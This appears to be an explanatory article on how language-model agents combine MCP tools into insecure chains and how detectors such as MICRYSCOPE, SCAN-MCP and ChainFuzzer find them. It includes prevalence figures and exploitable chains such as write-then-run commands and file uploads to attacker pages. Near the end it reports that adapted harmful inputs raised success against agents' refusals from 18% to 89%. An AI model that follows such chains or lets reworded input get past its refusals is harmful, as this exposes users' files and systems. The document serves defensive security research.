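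With a common MAC such as HMAC, an observer would learn only whether two files were identical. But the recipient would have to decrypt altered data before checking the tag, which can carry the same risk of exposing the contents as CBC without a MAC.

Passing a password to HKDF is a different kind of failure because it violates HKDF's requirement for its input. A CrySL-style rule could state that requirement, but the detector would still need to trace where the input came from.

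Researchers had studied the general problem before this result. In the 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems could each prevent secret inputs from affecting public outputs, yet leak secrets when connected. In 2001, Ran Canetti proposed a definition of security, called universal composability, under which a protocol stays secure alongside any others. Proving that a protocol meets this definition is difficult, and the proof covers the protocol under stated conditions, not every use of a function that returns a key as text.

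### Can static analysis really not find it?

Yan and colleagues' detector, MICRYSCOPE, examines source code, without running it, for insecure compositions that a model creates at run time. Their claim that static analysis alone cannot reveal such compositions is therefore too strong if taken literally. It is true of an analysis that follows only the calls written in the code, but analysts of other software have long followed more than those calls.

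An Android app, for example, has no main function that runs from start to finish. The Android system calls parts of the app when the user presses a button or returns to a screen. *FlowDroid* (Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues, 2014) describes an app with two such functions. `onRestart` reads a password from the screen and stores it, and `sendMessage` sends the stored password in a text message when the user presses a button. Neither function calls the other, and the password leaks only if `onRestart` runs first.

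FlowDroid solves this by generating the missing caller, an artificial function called the *dummy main method*. This function can call the app's parts in any order, including repeats, within Android's limits. For instance, a button's function can run only while its screen is active. Where the order depends on the user, the dummy main method contains a condition that the analysis can't evaluate, so the analysis considers both outcomes. It merges its results wherever two paths meet, so it doesn't have to check every possible order separately. On 39 small test apps, FlowDroid found 93% of the leaks, and 86% of its reports were correct. Researchers were still working on better dummy main methods ten years later, in *DMMPP* (2024).

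Library authors also publish functions without knowing who will call them. In *Call graph construction for Java libraries*, Reif, Eichberg and colleagues (2016) called it crucial to check that a library behaves as intended, but found little research on analysing libraries separately from the applications that use them. For the reverse problem, where the analyst has the application but not the library, Ali and Lhoták's *Averroes* generates a placeholder for the missing code. *Amandroid*, by Wei, Roy and colleagues, analyses Android components separately, then joins the results to cover a whole app or several apps. An analyst could examine several MCP servers connected to one host in a similar way.

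The same approach would work on the file-encryption server. An analyst could write an artificial caller that starts with the user's password and file. The caller may run any tool at any time, fill each parameter with any value it has, and keep the result for later calls. In one run, it passes the password to `derive_key` and the result to `encrypt_cbc`, and the analysis reports that the key lacks the guarantee a CrySL-style rule requires. In another run, the key comes from `secure_derive_key` and meets the rule, so the analysis can tell the two routes apart. Krüger and colleagues had already combined these techniques by using FlowDroid to build the call graphs for their own study.

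The drawback is the number of combinations. The three functions have four parameters in total, and the artificial caller can choose from up to five values: the password, the file and three results. That makes 20 possible links, of which only five fit the example's two routes. Most of the others are absurd, such as using the file's contents as the key. But the model could realistically make the mistake of passing the password straight to `encrypt_cbc`, which would accept it if it happened to be 16 bytes long.

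Zha and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. If order matters, 10 tools form 90 pairs and 32 tools form 992. The 32 tools also form 863,040 sequences of four different tools.

An analysis that reports every possible combination produces many false alarms. Arzt and colleagues warn that these can overwhelm security analysts so much that they stop using a tool. Filters reduce false alarms but can also remove reports of real flaws. When Zha and colleagues ran their detector, SCAN-MCP, on 100 servers without its evidence and pattern filters, it reported 96 tool chains, and they confirmed 27 of them. With the filters on, it reported 20, and they confirmed 19. The filters had removed 68 reports that the researchers could not confirm and 8 that were real flaws. The confirmed flaws were chains that an attacker could exploit, so the figures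 don't show how well such filters would work for weak encryption.

### What language models change

Analysts have dealt with unknown callers for years, and cryptographers have known since at least 2000 that secure parts can be insecure when combined. Language models make unknown callers harder to analyze, partly because of how data moves between tools. In the Android example, one function stores the password in a variable and the other reads it from there, so the link is visible in the code and the artificial caller only has to supply the order of the calls. When a model copies one tool's result into another tool's argument, the link isn't visible in either tool's code, so the analyst has to guess the link as well as the order.

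Android components can also send each other messages. Arzt and colleagues approximated these exchanges by treating outgoing messages as possible leaks and incoming ones as possible sources of private data. Treating tools similarly would flag almost every result and argument as a possible leak or source of private data.

A model can also shorten, reformat or replace a value between tool calls, whereas a variable returns exactly what the program stored in it. On a server with no `derive_key`, a model that needs a 16-byte key could cut the password to 16 bytes itself. The truncation would not appear in the server's code, and an artificial caller that only copied values would miss it.

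A developer who uses a library eventually writes a program that calls its functions, and a detector can check that program before release. Tools given to a language model usually have no such program. OpenAI's Programmatic Tool Calling does produce one, but only after a request arrives.

The handlers' code also doesn't show which combinations of tools a model is likely to choose, because that depends on the user's request, the tools' descriptions and the model itself. Static analysis with an artificial caller can show that an insecure combination is possible, but not how often a model would choose it.

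## How can an analysis find combinations that no code spells out?

An artificial caller can pass any value to any tool, so it produces the insecure combinations along with many absurd ones. To narrow them down, an analysis needs a reason to link two particular tools and a rule for deciding when the link is a flaw. MICRYSCOPE, by Yan and colleagues, applies rules about cryptography, including rules about keys. SCAN-MCP, by Zha and colleagues, and ChainFuzzer, by Wu and colleagues, search for chains that an attacker could exploit. They have no rules about keys, but they have better ways of linking `derive_key` to `encrypt_cbc` than MICRYSCOPE does.

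### How MICRYSCOPE builds its graph

Developers write MCP servers in more than ten programming languages, so MICRYSCOPE first translates the code into a common representation. A parser for each language turns the source code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its statements. MICRYSCOPE then creates a record for every function call in the tree, with the function's name, its location, its arguments and the variable that receives the result. It also labels each argument by type, such as a constant, a variable or the result of another function. MD5 calls look different in Python, Java and PHP, but their records have the same form, so one rule can cover all three.

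Next, MICRYSCOPE connects the records. A *must edge* marks a dependency written into the code. If one call stores its result in a variable that another call takes as an argument, MICRYSCOPE draws a must edge from the first call to the second. In `secure_derive_key`, one call generates the salt and another passes it to PBKDF2, so a must edge connects them.

A *may edge* is a dependency that arises only if the model chooses it. MICRYSCOPE draws one between two calls when both of these conditions hold:

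- The calls' purposes form a risky pattern. MICRYSCOPE sorts functions into groups such as "protect", "upload" and "mask", and some ordered pairs of groups count as risky.
- The calls share a resource or a variable name. A resource here is a file path, a message topic or another identifier that appears in the code as a constant.

Yan and colleagues give "protect" followed by "upload" as an example of a risky pattern. One call encrypts data and another uploads `user.db`. No variable passes between the calls, but MICRYSCOPE adds a may edge because they concern the same file. The warning makes sense, because the model might upload the original file instead of the encrypted copy. In the printed example, however, only the upload call contains the file's name, so the analysis would first have to trace the encrypted data back to `user.db`.

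Finally, MICRYSCOPE runs taint analysis over the graph. It follows outside data forward from sources to sinks and traces each argument back to where its value came from. If a program stores a fixed string in one variable, copies it to a second and uses the second as a key, the backward trace shows that the key is hard-coded. MICRYSCOPE then compares each path with its misuse rules.

### Does the password example produce an edge?

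In the password example, Yan and colleagues draw the key as a may edge because it could come from either key function. But their published pseudocode does not clearly produce that edge.

The first difficulty is that the records represent calls in the source code. Only the model calls `derive_key`, and nothing on the server does, so under a literal reading the function has no record. The truncation has no record either, because Python truncates a value with square brackets, not a function call.

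Even if MICRYSCOPE added a record for each tool, a "may" edge would still need a risky pattern, and the paper describes no group for functions that make keys. The edge would also need a shared resource or variable name. Neither function mentions a fixed file or identifier, so only the variable names could match. `derive_key` takes `password`, while `encrypt_cbc` takes `data` and `key`, so they share no parameter name. The key is the output of `derive_key`, but this step of the pseudocode compares only inputs.

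The step for must edges does compare outputs with inputs, but it could link the wrong functions. If `secure_derive_key` stored its result in a variable called `key`, the pseudocode would match that name to the `key` argument in `encrypt_cbc` and draw a must edge, even though the code doesn't pass the result to `encrypt_cbc`. MICRYSCOPE tracks which variables are visible in each function, which should prevent this mistake, but the pseudocode omits that check.

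The actual software may do more than the pseudocode. Yan and colleagues also describe grouping variables under common names that reflect where their values came from, which could connect the two functions. But the link would still depend on how developers name things, so renaming the parameter from `key` to `secret` might remove it without changing what the model can do.

Shared names can also create false links. Cloud storage services often use "key" for the name of a stored file. A server might offer `encrypt(data, key)` and `upload(bucket, key)`, where the first `key` is a secret and the second is a file name. The two calls form the risky pattern and share a variable name, so they would get a may edge even if they never handle the same data.

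### The eight rules

An edge only shows that data might pass between two calls. MICRYSCOPE also needs a rule that the combination breaks before it can report a flaw. Yan and colleagues mention ten rules at one point but list eight.

| Rule | What it covers | Does the weak route break it? |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | An encryption key or API key written into the code | No, the user supplies the password |
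| R2 | A constant IV or salt | No, the IV is new each time and there is no salt |
| R3 | A weak hash function, such as MD5, used for security | No, it uses no hash function |
| R4 | Password-based encryption with too few iterations or other weak settings | Perhaps |
| R5 | A random number generator started from a fixed value | No |
| R6 | ECB mode | No, it uses CBC |
| R7 | Encryption without an integrity check | Yes, whatever the key |
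| R8 | Outdated algorithms such as DES and RC4 | No, it uses AES |

R4 is the rule that most closely matches a truncated password. Read broadly, it covers the weak route, which derives a key from a password with no iterations. But a detector usually checks such a rule by reading the settings of a call to a function like PBKDF2, and `derive_key` contains no such call.

Taint analysis doesn't distinguish the two routes, because both carry the password from the user to an encryption call. MICRYSCOPE would need a rule that a password must pass through a suitable KDF before it becomes a key. CrySL can express that kind of requirement, but none of the eight rules does so directly.

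MICRYSCOPE should still flag the server under R7, but it would give the same warning if `derive_key` did not exist, so the warning wouldn't show that it had found the insecure combination. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not fully capture keys derived through user interaction, and a password typed into a conversation is a clear example.

### How SCAN-MCP asks about every pair of tools

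Zha and colleagues ask a language model whether one tool could affect another, instead of comparing names. They add fixed checks around its answers because a model can propose links that don't exist.

SCAN-MCP must first find the code behind each tool, which can be hard because projects register tools in different ways. In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) examined 100 Python projects and found that 54 used decorators, while another 32 used custom or mixed arrangements or matched no known pattern. In 100 JavaScript and TypeScript projects, the most common arrangement was a dispatcher.

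SCAN-MCP works through a server in five steps:

1. It searches the code for places that register tools, and a model proposes a handler for each one. SCAN-MCP accepts the proposal only if the handler is in a file that the registration code can reach, the surrounding code connects it to the tool, and the reported function or branch really is at that location. It drops tools that fail these checks.
2. It collects the handler's code and the code of every local function the handler calls, directly or indirectly. Calls to outside libraries stay in the collected code as notes with the function's name and arguments.
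3. A model writes a short summary of each tool and labels its sources and sinks from a fixed list, which includes user input, file writes, network requests and command execution. The instructions ask the model to cite the relevant code, and simple pattern checks look for known operations.
4. For every ordered pair of tools, a model answers whether the first could feed data to the second and whether it could enable the second by meeting a condition that the second needs. One "yes" is enough to create a link.
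5. Fixed filters select chains of linked tools. The first tool must take untrusted input, and the last must be able to affect the server or expose something to the network. At least one link must carry data. A chain can't repeat a tool or contain more than four.

In the write-and-run example, the tool that writes files can feed the tool that runs commands. The chain starts with untrusted input and ends in command execution, so it passes the filters.

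Enabling links cover cases where nothing obvious passes between the tools. Zha and colleagues describe a browser server with separate tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file. The click sends no file, but it opens the page's file selector, which the upload tool needs.

The model answers the pair question from the tools' names and summaries alone, so it can miss a connection that appears only in the code. If two tools use the same temporary folder and neither summary mentions it, the model may answer "no" to both questions, and SCAN-MCP then never compares the two tools' code. A later step examines the code, but only for chains whose links the model has already accepted.

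In the password example, a model given only the tool names would very likely answer that `derive_key` can feed `encrypt_cbc`, because one produces a key and the other needs one. But the chain would probably fail the filter for its last tool, since returning encrypted data neither affects the server nor exposes anything to the network. If `encrypt_cbc` saved its output to a file, the chain might pass, but SCAN-MCP would treat it as a possible unsafe file write, regardless of the weak key.

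### What checking every pair costs

A server with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Order matters because a tool that writes a file can pass the file to one that runs it, but the reverse may not be true.

Zha and colleagues measured the time and cost on a server with 22 tools. Each pair took 0.44 seconds and cost $0.00041, with ten processes running in parallel. The other rows of this table apply the same rates to servers of other sizes.

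| Tools | Ordered pairs | Model cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | $0.04 | 40 seconds |
| 22 | 462 | $0.19 | 3.4 minutes |
| 50 | 2,450 | $1.00 | 18 minutes |
| 100 | 9,900 | $4.06 | 73 minutes |

These costs are manageable, and most servers in the study had fewer than ten tools. Finding each tool's handler costs about $0.007, so the pair questions become the more expensive step only when a server has about 18 or more tools.

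The number of possible chains grows quickly with their length. If every pair of tools on the 22-tool server were linked, there would be 185,262 chains of two to four tools, and assessing them all at about $0.0015 each would cost about $278. SCAN-MCP avoids most of this cost because the model rejects most pairs and the filters remove many of the remaining chains. Limiting chains to four tools also keeps the search small, but SCAN-MCP then misses any flaw that needs five or more.

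MICRYSCOPE also compares every pair of calls, but by their labels and names, which takes very little computation. In tests by Yan and colleagues, translating the code into the common representation took more than half the running time.

### How ChainFuzzer works backwards

Wu and colleagues narrow the search by starting at the end of the chain, with a list of Python functions that can do serious damage if an attacker controls their input. These functions run system commands, execute code, send network requests, fill in page templates or query databases.

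A tool counts as a dangerous endpoint only if its input can reach one of these functions. ChainFuzzer checks this by tracing the function's argument backwards through the tool's code. A tool that always runs the same command doesn't count, because its input can't change the command. About a fifth of the tools in the study were dangerous endpoints, so ChainFuzzer could ignore every chain that ended in another tool.

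From each endpoint, ChainFuzzer looks for tools that could supply that endpoint's input. It links two tools directly if the output of one, or a field within that output, fits a parameter of the other. It links them indirectly if one can save content and the other can later read or run saved content. Unlike MICRYSCOPE, it doesn't need a matching file name in the code, which helps with the write-and-run example, where the model chooses the file name during the conversation.

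These rules produce many implausible chains because many tools accept and return text. Wu and colleagues give the example of a tool that summarises a document and another that creates a database index. Both handle strings, but a user would be unlikely to ask for the output of one to be passed to the other. A language model therefore reads each chain and discards those that don't form a sensible workflow.

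This filter is reasonable for finding what an ordinary request might produce, but it could remove chains that matter. An attacker can use a chain that no sensible workflow would include, and a model may produce one by mistake.

ChainFuzzer would miss the password example. Its list of dangerous functions contains no cryptographic operations, so its backward search never starts from `encrypt_cbc`, even though the output of `derive_key` fits that function's key parameter and the two form a sensible workflow.

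### How the three approaches compare

| | MICRYSCOPE | SCAN-MCP | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What links two tools | A variable passed in the code, or a risky pattern with a shared resource or variable name | A model's judgement that one tool can feed or enable the other | An output that fits an input, or saved content that another tool can read or run |
| What counts as a flaw | A break of one of eight cryptographic rules | A path from untrusted input to an operation that affects the server or the network | Outside input that can reach a function on a list of dangerous ones |
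| What it examines together | The code of one project | The tools of one server | The tools of one agent application |
| `derive_key` and `encrypt_cbc` | Link uncertain, and only R7 clearly applies | Link likely, but encryption is not a listed danger | Types fit, but the search never starts there |

The bottom row suggests a fairly simple improvement, in which an analyst takes the links from SCAN-MCP and applies a rule that a password must go through a suitable KDF before it becomes an encryption key. The model's judgement would supply the missing connection between the tools, and the rule would distinguish `derive_key` from `secure_derive_key`. None of the three studies tests this combination.

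Such an analysis would still share some limitations of MICRYSCOPE and SCAN-MCP, which can miss details that are determined only while a program runs. Yan and colleagues note that MICRYSCOPE may overlook an unsafe IV if the program computes it from the system clock, because the code contains no constant to flag, only a variable whose value the analysis can't work out. SCAN-MCP can miss tools that a program generates while running, and links through resources that can be identified only then.

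Wrapper functions can also cause an analysis to miss insecure code. MICRYSCOPE missed a weak hash in a server for MongoDB Atlas, a database service. The developer had wrapped the standard MD5 function in their own function, and joined an API key and other values into one string before hashing it. Yan and colleagues explain that this obscured the role of the sensitive values. SCAN-MCP should handle wrappers in the server's own code better, because it collects the functions that a handler calls, but it doesn't examine the code of external libraries. ChainFuzzer can recognise a dangerous operation only if its list includes the function that performs it.

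SCAN-MCP also excludes chains that cross from one server to another. This could matter a great deal for encryption, because a user might connect one vendor's password tool and another vendor's encryption tool to the same application. Three servers with ten tools each have 270 ordered pairs of tools within servers and 600 between them. Zha and colleagues leave cross-server chains to future work, partly because servers can share data through many channels, including files, web requests and credentials.

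### Newer analyses of agent data flow

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines tools from several servers. One of its test agents has 43 functions across tools for WhatsApp, email, notes and a web browser. AgentRaft first checks whether the type of data one function returns could fit another's input, and only then uses a model to judge whether the link makes sense. This avoids querying the model about pairs that could never exchange data.

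Their four test agents have 13,682 ordered pairs of functions in total, and human reviewers found that the first function could supply data needed by the second in only 720 of them, or about 5%. In the password example, the type check can't tell a password from an encoded key, so the model would have to distinguish them using the functions' descriptions and parameter names.

Lin and colleagues also define a flaw differently, by comparing what an agent sends with what the user wanted. In their example, a user asks an agent to email a payment date to an auditor, and the agent sends the whole record, including the card number. They define the over-exposed data as

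D_OE = (D_trans ∖ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

Here D_trans is the retrieved data that the agent sends, D_int is what the user asked it to send, D_nec is anything else the task requires, and D_total is everything the agent retrieved. Detecting weak encryption requires a similar comparison with the user's purpose. But AgentRaft checks only data that reaches a third party, so it wouldn't flag a badly encrypted file that stays with the user.

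In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) include the agent as a node in the graph. Each tool has one edge that carries arguments from the agent and another that carries results back. An agent with ten tools therefore needs 20 of these edges, whereas linking every ordered pair of tools directly would take 90. The password example appears as a path from `derive_key` through the agent to `encrypt_cbc`.

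The drawback is that the same edges connect every tool to every other tool. The graph shows that a key *could* travel from one tool to another, but not whether that path is more worrying than the other 89. AgentFlow also doesn't examine the code inside the tools, where the truncation happens. Wang and colleagues suggest that their graph could help find unsafe combinations of tools, but they don't test this. The graph does capture shared memory, through which one agent can pass information to another, and any requirement for human approval before a tool runs.

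MCP-BiFlow, the detector built by Hou and colleagues, looks inside tools. It traces arguments to sensitive operations, which shows how a later tool in a chain might misuse its input. It also traces outside content to the result a tool returns, which shows how an earlier tool might produce dangerous output. But each path stays within a single tool, so MCP-BiFlow doesn't connect one tool's output to another's input.

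Other work tries to judge a dangerous operation by its context. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that contain the same command. In the first, the agent's input reaches the command. In the second, the code replaces that input with a fixed value beforehand. In the third, the input reaches the command after the code checks it against a list of permitted values. A search for the command alone would treat all three alike, so Cui's analysis also records where the input came from and what checks the code applies.

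Cui gives many of these relationships names that begin with "may", to mark evidence that an input may reach an operation or that a check may protect it. MICRYSCOPE's may edges instead mark a choice left to the model. Cui's caution is necessary because, as in the write-and-run example, an analysis could correctly record the command tool's filter even though the other tool bypasses it.

All these methods would be easier to trust if someone could watch the data move. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this for known flaws in open-source software. They run an agent's task once with the flawed software and once with the corrected version, then compare the runs to see how far the flaw's effects spread.

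Their results show that a plausible link can break on the way to the model. In 15 of 51 cases, the effect of a flaw appeared in the tool's output, but the host application removed or converted it before the result reached the model. An analysis of the server's code alone could not predict this.

A developer could test the password example similarly, by running the same request once with `derive_key` and once with `secure_derive_key` and following the key each time. But Ji and colleagues' method starts from a flaw that somebody has already identified, so the developer would first need a reason to suspect `derive_key`.

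## How common are insecure combinations in real tools?

No one appears to have published a count of how often combinations of tools produce weak encryption. Yan and colleagues counted cryptographic mistakes in MCP servers, but they did not separate mistakes inside one function from those that depend on which tools the model combines. Studies by Zha and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues confirmed hundreds of flaws that involve several tools, but they focused on flaws that an attacker could exploit. The closest thing to a rate comes from Zha and colleagues, who confirmed at least one exploitable chain on nine of 100 sampled servers.

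### Cryptographic mistakes in MCP servers

Yan and colleagues collected 9,403 MCP servers from GitHub and seven online directories for a December 2025 study. The detector MICRYSCOPE found cryptographic code in 720 of them and flagged 142 for using cryptography incorrectly. That is 19.7% of the servers that use cryptography, or 1.5% of all the servers. The researchers checked the 142 by hand and agreed with the detector on every one.

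The paper does not report how many of the 142 depend on a combination that a model makes at run time, although finding such combinations was one of the detector's main purposes. The breakdown by rule suggests that there were few. The most common misuse was encryption without an integrity check (R7), and weak hash functions (R3) and fixed random seeds (R5) also stood out. A developer can make any of these mistakes inside a single function. Most R7 reports came from code that runs a cipher without requesting an authentication tag. The paper does not single out R4, the rule closest to the shortened password.

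By the paper's own counts, Smithery Registry, one of the directories, has a misuse rate of 24.5%, the same as Mcpmarket's. The abstract describes Smithery as having "42% insecure servers", but 42% is its share of the 142 servers with misuse.

| Directory | Servers with cryptography | Servers with misuse | Share of the 142 | Misuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery Registry | 245 | 60 | 42% | 24.5% |
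| Mcpmarket | 216 | 53 | 37% | 24.5% |
| Pulse MCP | 153 | 14 | 10% | 9.2% |
| Four others | 106 | 15 | 11% | 14.2% |

The programming language makes a clearer difference. Misuse appeared in 66 of the 202 Python servers with cryptography (33%) and in 62 of the 474 JavaScript servers (13%). The data for Pulse MCP include no Python servers, which helps explain its low rate.

### How many mistakes did the detector miss?

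Yan and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen servers that MICRYSCOPE had cleared and found misuse in 5, which they report as 5% false negatives. This is not a false-negative rate in the usual sense, which is the share of real flaws that a detector misses.

MICRYSCOPE flagged 142 of the 720 servers with cryptography and cleared the other 578. If 5% of the cleared servers contain misuse, it missed about 29, and the true total is about 171. Its *recall*, the share of flawed servers that it found, is then 142/171, or about 83%, so it missed about 17% of flawed servers rather than 5%. Misuse would then affect about 24% of servers with cryptography instead of 19.7%.

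An estimate from a sample of 100 is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed servers is about 12 to 65, which corresponds to recall between 69% and 92%.

The estimate also assumes that the 100 sampled servers came from the 578, but the paper doesn't specify this. If they came from all 9,261 servers without a reported misuse, the same 5% would imply about 463 missed servers and a recall below 25%. The paper also doesn't explain whether the people who checked the sample considered how a model might combine a server's tools, so the recall figure may not apply to insecure compositions.

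### Three cases with the fault in one place

Each of the paper's three case studies concerns a single function or setting. In the first, developers had written API keys for language models into the code of two servers. Anyone who read the code could use the keys at the owner's expense. Yan and colleagues reported exposed keys to the vendors, who revoked several of them.

The second case is a server whose cryptographic tools include one that encrypts with the outdated DES cipher in ECB mode. This case is the closest to the password example, because a model might pick that tool for a user who asked only for encryption. But the encryption would be weak no matter which tool ran before it, so a reviewer could find the flaw by reading that one function.

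The third is a server for 1Panel, a tool for managing deployments. It logs in with a token made by joining a fixed word, an API key and the time, then hashing the result with MD5. Yan and colleagues warn that attackers could forge tokens because MD5 is open to preimage and collision attacks. The practical attacks on MD5 produce collisions, which are two inputs with the same hash, and these would not reveal the API key. An attacker who captured a token could test guesses at the key very quickly, so the danger depends mostly on how easy the key is to guess. The server's developer may also have had no choice, since the server has to compute the token the way 1Panel expects.

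### Tool chains that an attacker could exploit

Zha and colleagues gathered 17,972 projects between April and July 2025. They removed duplicates, projects that were not MCP servers, and servers without a working link or any tools, which left 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP skipped about 11% of the tools because it could not locate their code. It produced 27,123 reports from the rest, of which 8,422 describe tool chains.

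Each report at this stage is a language model's untested prediction that a sequence of calls will produce an observable effect, such as a new file or a network request. To find out how many predictions were correct, the researchers randomly sampled 100 servers, balanced by directory and programming language, and tested every report about those servers in an isolated virtual machine. They counted a report as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurred.

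The researchers confirmed 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains. Some of the unconfirmed reports may be correct, because some tests needed login details or storage services that the researchers didn't have. Twenty chain reports are too few for a precise estimate of the confirmation rate, which has a 95% interval of about 76% to 99%.

The 19 chains came from nine servers. The interval for the share of servers with a confirmed chain is about 5% to 16%. This range is more likely to be too low than too high, because SCAN-MCP doesn't look for chains that span servers, and its filters removed eight other chains that the researchers could confirm. Of the 20 reported chains, eleven had two tools, six had three and three had four.

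The researchers then tested whether the chains needed more than one tool. They ran the last tool in each chain alone, with the same starting state and attacker privileges, and tried several kinds of input. The predicted effect occurred in none of the 19 cases. This is the best evidence in the three studies that the combination itself matters.

The control covers only the last tool, though. In the write-and-run example, the first tool may be dangerous on its own, because a tool that can write anywhere on a disk could overwrite an important file. An input the researchers didn't try might also have worked.

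### How other scanners did on the same servers

Zha and colleagues ran four other methods on the 100 servers and tested the reports in the same way.

| Method | How it works | Chain reports confirmed | Single-tool reports confirmed | All reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Searches code for known patterns | 0 of 0 | 27 of 141 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent's scanner, based on a language model | 0 of 0 | 70 of 191 | 37% |
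| mcp-scanner | Cisco's scanner, which compares a tool's code with its description | 0 of 0 | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Language model alone | Reads the raw source code | 6 of 8 | 58 of 118 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | Finds each tool's code, then links the tools | 19 of 20 | 105 of 130 | 83% |

The first three methods reported no chains because, as configured here, they examined one tool at a time. Their results show that common scanners don't check for chains, but not how well they would detect them if configured to do so.

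The language model alone is a fairer comparison. It found six real chains, and SCAN-MCP found the same six and 13 more. Both used Grok-4-fast, a model from 2025, for the main reasoning, so a stronger current model might find more on its own.

SCAN-MCP also missed real flaws in single tools. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 that SCAN-MCP did not report, and the language model on its own found 44. Nobody knows how many chains SCAN-MCP missed, because counting them would require a full list of the exploitable chains on those servers. A server with no reports may therefore still be unsafe.

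The researchers also switched off parts of SCAN-MCP one at a time. Without the step that links tools, it reported the same 130 single-tool problems and no chains. This was nearly guaranteed because that step proposes the chains, but it confirms that the single-tool analysis recovered none of the 19 chains. Less predictably, SCAN-MCP also reported no chains without the step that collects each tool's code, and the researchers could confirm only 46 of its 215 single-tool reports. Linking two tools evidently depends on first working out what each one does.

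### Why 31% of reports is not a rate

Chains make up 31% of SCAN-MCP's 27,123 reports. Zha and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a measure of prevalence. It is neither the share of servers that have an insecure combination nor the share of flaws that involve several tools.

The sample shows how far off such a reading could be.

| | All 10,121 servers | Sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reports per server | 0.83 | 0.20 |
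| Single-tool reports per server | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| Chains as a share of reports | 31% | 13% |

Large servers explain part of the gap. Those with at least 50 tools account for 30.9% of all chain reports, but none in the sample. Without these servers, the full collection still has nearly 0.6 chain reports per server, almost three times the sample's rate. The sample therefore looks unusual in some other way too, and its success rate of 19 in 20 may not hold for the thousands of untested reports.

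Repetition also inflates the count. If a server has one unsafe command tool and five tools that can pass it input, SCAN-MCP could report five chains that a developer would fix with one change. The researchers grouped the chain reports by server version, final tool and type of flaw, which reduced 8,422 reports to 6,848 groups. They counted single-tool reports once per tool-level result file, whereas the same tool can appear in any number of chains.

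### Two confirmed chains and a disputed report

One confirmed chain was the write-and-run example, and another involved the browser server's upload tool. In the browser test, the agent opened a mock attacker website, clicked to open its file selector and successfully uploaded a private file from the local computer.

Zha and colleagues reported the problem to the vendor of a widely used browser-automation server. The vendor first replied that the problem was outside the project's declared security scope. About two weeks later, an update changed how the upload tool handles file paths, which fixed the reported behaviour. The paper does not name the vendor or show that the report prompted the change. Still, the vendor's decision to make the upload tool stricter is hard to reconcile with its first reply.

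The vendor's first answer is understandable if one looks at each tool separately. A browser tool is supposed to open pages, click on things and upload files. Whether an upload is harmful depends on who chose the file and who runs the website, and the upload tool has no information about either.

*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes a similar chain in Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. One tool could add a file from outside the project to the next set of changes. This disclosed nothing by itself, but a second tool, which displays those changes, would then reveal the file's contents. The flaw is now listed in the public CVE catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

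The browser and Git server chains would each fail if one tool had a stricter check. The upload tool could limit which files it accepts, and the Git tool could refuse files outside the project. The command tool in the write-and-run chain relied on a list of forbidden words, which many reviewers would consider too weak. These chains are therefore ambiguous in the same way as `derive_key`, because the harm appears only when a model combines the tools, but a strict reviewer could have objected to one of them beforehand.

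### Agent applications with many tools

Wu and colleagues report a much higher share. In their March 2026 study of 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools, 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities (83%) needed several tools. Nineteen of the 20 applications had at least one vulnerability.

ChainFuzzer found 199 tools that could do serious damage and 2,388 candidate chains leading to them. For 2,213 of the chains, it produced a request that made the agent follow the whole chain five times in a row. It then tested whether harmful input could pass through the chain to the dangerous operation.

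The way the applications were chosen made a high share more likely. Each needed at least 2,000 GitHub stars and had to support workflows with several tools. They averaged about 50 tools each, compared with about nine for the servers that Zha and colleagues collected, and more tools mean more possible routes. Some of the 20 applications, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, are toolkits from which developers pick the parts they need, so tools in the same project may never appear together in a finished product.

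The choice of which flaws to look for had a similar effect. ChainFuzzer looks for five kinds, and in all five the harm depends on outside input reaching a dangerous operation, which other tools can easily supply. It doesn't look for API keys in source code or outdated ciphers, which usually involve only one function. A search that included the kinds of mistakes Yan and colleagues found would probably have produced a lower share of multi-tool flaws.

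The number of separate faults behind the 365 vulnerabilities is also uncertain. Each ends in one of 199 tools, so some tools must account for several, and one repair might remove more than one vulnerability.

A more serious problem is the lack of a control like the one Zha and colleagues ran. The final tool's own input can reach the dangerous operation, so an attacker who persuaded the model to call that tool directly with a harmful argument might not need the chain. This matters most for the 225 of the 365 vulnerabilities that a malicious user would trigger. In the other 140, the harmful content comes from a source such as a web page or stored document, and it may reach the final tool only through earlier tools.

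The closest thing to a control is a run of ChainFuzzer without the step that builds chains, which leaves it testing tools one at a time. In that run it found 63 vulnerabilities, the same as the number of single-tool flaws in the full results, and they were of three kinds instead of five. But Wu and colleagues didn't test the final tool in each of the 302 chains on its own, so some of the flaws found in those chains may not meet the strict definition of an insecure composition.

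The results also show what a persistent tester can achieve rather than what happens in everyday use. For a sample of 200 chains, ChainFuzzer's first requests asked the agent to use the tools in the right order, but the agent completed the whole chain in only 27% of runs. After the requests were automatically rewritten, that rose to 95%. The agent also often refused harmful input. In 500 attempts on confirmed vulnerabilities, such input succeeded 18% of the time unmodified and 89% after the researchers adapted it. All 20 applications ran on GPT-5.1, and a newer model might follow chains more reliably, refuse more often, or both.

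### What the confirmed flaws involve

Most of the evidence concerns commands, files and access. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 200 let an attacker run commands or code. Another 97 let the attacker choose where the application sends a web request, 45 affected database queries and 23 affected page templates.

Zha and colleagues sorted their reports by OWASP category. Half of the 8,422 chain reports fell under broken access control, which includes tools that can reach too many files, and 27% fell under injection, which includes running an attacker's commands. The paper doesn't list OWASP's category for cryptographic failures separately. Any such reports would be among the 658 chains grouped as "others", and there are probably few, because SCAN-MCP does not treat encryption as a dangerous endpoint.

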